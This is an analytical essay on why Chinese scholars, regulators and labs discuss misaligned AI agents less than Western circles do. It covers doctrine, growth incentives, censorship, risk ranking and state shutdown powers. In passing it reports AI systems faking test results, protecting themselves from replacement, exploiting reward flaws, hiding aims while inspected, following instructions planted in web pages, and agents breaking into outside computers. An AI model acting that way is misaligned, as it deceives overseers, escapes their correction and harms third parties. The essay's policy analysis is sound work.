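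What scholars read probably explains much of the difference. Sun and Wang cite the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in Chinese in 2015, and a 2024 Chinese article on "deceptive value alignment" from a general social science journal. They also cite a 2025 Anthropic document that they read as evidence of AI protecting itself from replacement. A scholar who starts with *Capital* will read a lot about factory owners but won't come across machines faking test results, so Marxism does have a limited influence on what schools of Marxism write about AI.

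But the journals don't divide neatly. Three months later, the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* published a paper by Wang and Zhang (2026), two philosophers at Dalian University of Technology. *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development* dismisses the fear that AI might rule people as a "deification" of the technology. It cites historical materialism for the view that labor made people human. Wang and Zhang imagine an intelligent knife that replaces the master butcher of the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, and they worry about what the butcher would lose rather than whether the knife might cut the wrong thing.

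They dismiss the fear for reasons that don't depend on Marxism. They cite the American computer scientist Erik Larson on the limits of AI, and they use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking to argue that AI imitates only part of the brain and will always lack human intuition. This argument doesn't apply to many misaligned agents, because a system can hide blackouts without intuition.

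A few articles can't establish what either kind of journal usually publishes. Someone would have to draw a random sample from each, count the articles on deception, and allow for authors choosing journals that suit their subjects.

### Growth, competition and distance

Government priorities, rather than philosophy, explain part of the scarcity. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Graylin reports that local leaders are judged on jobs, business growth and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A mayor can improve the first three by attracting an AI company, but not by asking whether the company's agent might hide its aims, at least until something goes wrong.

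The pursuit of growth can't explain the whole pattern, though. American politicians want growth too, yet people in the United States discuss misaligned AI a great deal. China has also accepted costs to its AI companies in order to control content and protect children. The pursuit of growth may explain why officials ignore risks they consider speculative, but not why they consider only some risks speculative.

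Commercial pressure explains the scarcity at the laboratories better than the doctrine does. Graylin found that selling text chatbots in China brings in little money, and that developers consider existing rules a burden. Several told him that American limits on chip exports make safety worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will cut its testing first. These developers want the chips, so they have an interest in saying this. If they are right, laboratories with more computing power should spend a larger share of it on safety. An October 2026 issue of the Concordia AI newsletter covers a new safety department at ByteDance, one of China's richest technology companies, which fits that prediction. The same issue covers DeepSeek's work on agents that exploit flaws in their reward, which suggests that a smaller company can study the problem too.

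Some Chinese experts also think the danger is real but distant. CAICT ranks governance measures by the severity of a risk, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives loss of control over highly advanced AI a "medium-low" priority, because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely soon. Zeng Yi's center surveyed Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields and found that 76 percent thought AI at or above the human level was possible, but most didn't expect it before 2050.

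If this is the main reason, official concern should rise when the danger looks closer, even if the doctrine stays the same. The warnings of September 2026 fit this pattern, since they followed reports that summer of AI agents breaking into outside computers. But the timing doesn't prove that the break-ins caused the warnings. Xi had already spoken about loss of control on 17 July, after the attack on the AI company Hugging Face but before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

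CAICT's formula assigns a low priority to a disaster that would be hard to reverse, based on a probability that nobody can estimate with much confidence. This can also lead to a mistake that has nothing to do with Marxism, since a Western agency that multiplied severity by a guessed probability could make it too.

### Censorship and foreign contacts

Political controls clearly affect what companies test. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the list of 31 risks in China's content standard protects users but puts the regime's political security first. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites a July 2026 study that found officials were increasingly building political requirements into technical standards for generative AI. A company with ten testers wouldn't need a philosophical reason to assign nine of them to political content. A forbidden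 answer about a party leader could prompt the regulator to act the next day, while a hidden aim in the model may never be discovered.

There is less evidence that censors suppress discussion of misaligned agents. In March 2026, state agencies warned the public about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent popular in China. The national cybersecurity response team said that it could misread users' intentions and follow malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The Ministry of State Security then issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's lobster mascot. Concordia AI reports that the title drew more than 1 million views on a popular social network. These warnings were mostly about attackers and errors, but the authorities clearly didn't object to public worry about AI agents.

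Censorship might still conceal incidents. A company that caught its AI agent deceiving engineers could keep quiet to avoid embarrassing itself or the government. Companies elsewhere also have reasons to hide such failures, so researchers would need reliable incident reports from several countries to compare how much is concealed in each.

Lack of contact with the West was once a reasonable explanation for the scarcity of misalignment scenarios, because much of the argument about misaligned superintelligence developed in small English-speaking circles. It no longer explains the scarcity well among leading Chinese scientists. The 14-member steering committee of Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes Yao, Zhou, two professors from Tsinghua University and the head of Concordia AI. They served with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark,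 who have all warned about losing control of AI. China also took part in the *International AI Safety Report*, according to China Daily.

Contact may still matter for less prominent scholars. A professor at a provincial school of Marxism reads and cites other scholars of Marxism and doesn't attend workshops in Singapore. The doctrine and the lack of contact would then reinforce each other. Researchers could learn more by asking engineers who have worked in both Chinese and foreign laboratories which subjects they dropped when they moved, and why.

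### How outside analysts judge the change

Some outsiders see a real change in Chinese thinking. Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection as Graylin, calls Xi's reference to AI safety in July 2026 "groundbreaking". He recalls a leading safety researcher joking at the conference that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". Triolo says that *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, used to mean mainly public safety and social stability, but this is beginning to change. He also describes a division of labor in which Shanghai institutions build tests for advanced models while Beijing institutions decide which risks to test for.

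Triolo and Graylin attended the same conference and came away with different impressions, largely because they describe different people. Graylin bases his judgment on companies and contacts close to the regulators, while Triolo bases his on specialized safety institutions. Graylin himself notes that loss of control is gaining attention at some of those institutions. Both can be right if China's safety experts have changed their minds faster than the companies that build its models. Triolo adds that there is little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, so the experts may be unable to make companies act on their concerns.

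MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is more hopeful. Its July 2026 memo collects statements by Xi, other officials and scientists as signs that China is willing to cooperate. The statements are genuine, but not all of them concern misaligned agents. Premier Li Qiang's 2025 call for a global framework, for example, would also make sense from a government interested only in trade and technical standards. MIRI has long argued for international limits on superintelligence, which gives it a reason to look for willing partners. The memo also leaves out discouraging signals, since its purpose is to collect promising ones.

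Earlier assessments were more cautious. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that China was talking more concretely about catastrophic risks while investing heavily in AI. An article reproduced on Longterm Wiki called the country's other efforts against such risks "zygotic", or barely begun. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer wrote that China's safety rhetoric had been mostly symbolic, but that the government's detailed work on risks and countermeasures might be giving it substance.

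Analysts can also read new meaning into wording that hasn't changed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) interpreted the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" in an essay on national security as a sign of concern about loss of control. Since "controllable" has several official meanings, the slogan alone is weak evidence. Outsiders can learn more from work that costs money. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had to pay staff and use scarce computing power to test 20 models for deception and other dangers, whereas writing a diplomatic speech requires no such resources.

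### Why the doctrine might help

The doctrine could make it easier to act against a misaligned agent, even if it makes such an agent harder to imagine. It demands that people control AI and gives private companies no right to resist the state. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). On that view, a government that wants rapid development has a reason to invest in control.

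The state has shown that it can stop a product without having to prove that the product harmed anyone. Under the July 2026 rules on human-like AI, platforms whose chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users must submit a security assessment. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down their custom chatbots before the deadline, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants to extend this power to extreme risks. Zhou cites scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, and proposes a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of a dangerous AI technology. Strict conditions would limit abuse. The power would be a later addition to a comprehensive AI law, and Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers don't yet agree on whether such a law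 is needed.

Even the claim that AI can never be a subject is useful when an official has to decide whether to shut a system down. If software is only a tool, it has no right to keep running, and the official doesn't have to weigh its interests against people's safety. Philosophers who treat AI as a second subject would find that decision harder. The same claim becomes dangerous if it leads the official to assume that a tool can't hide anything and nobody needs to check.

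The power to stop a company is also useful only if someone knows when to use it. Regulators could see the custom chatbots, count their users and set a deadline, but they would have no warning about a misaligned model that behaved well whenever engineers inspected it. Closing the chatbots probably cost the three companies little. Stopping China's best model because a few engineers distrusted its aims would cost far more, and officials would have to do it before anyone had been hurt.
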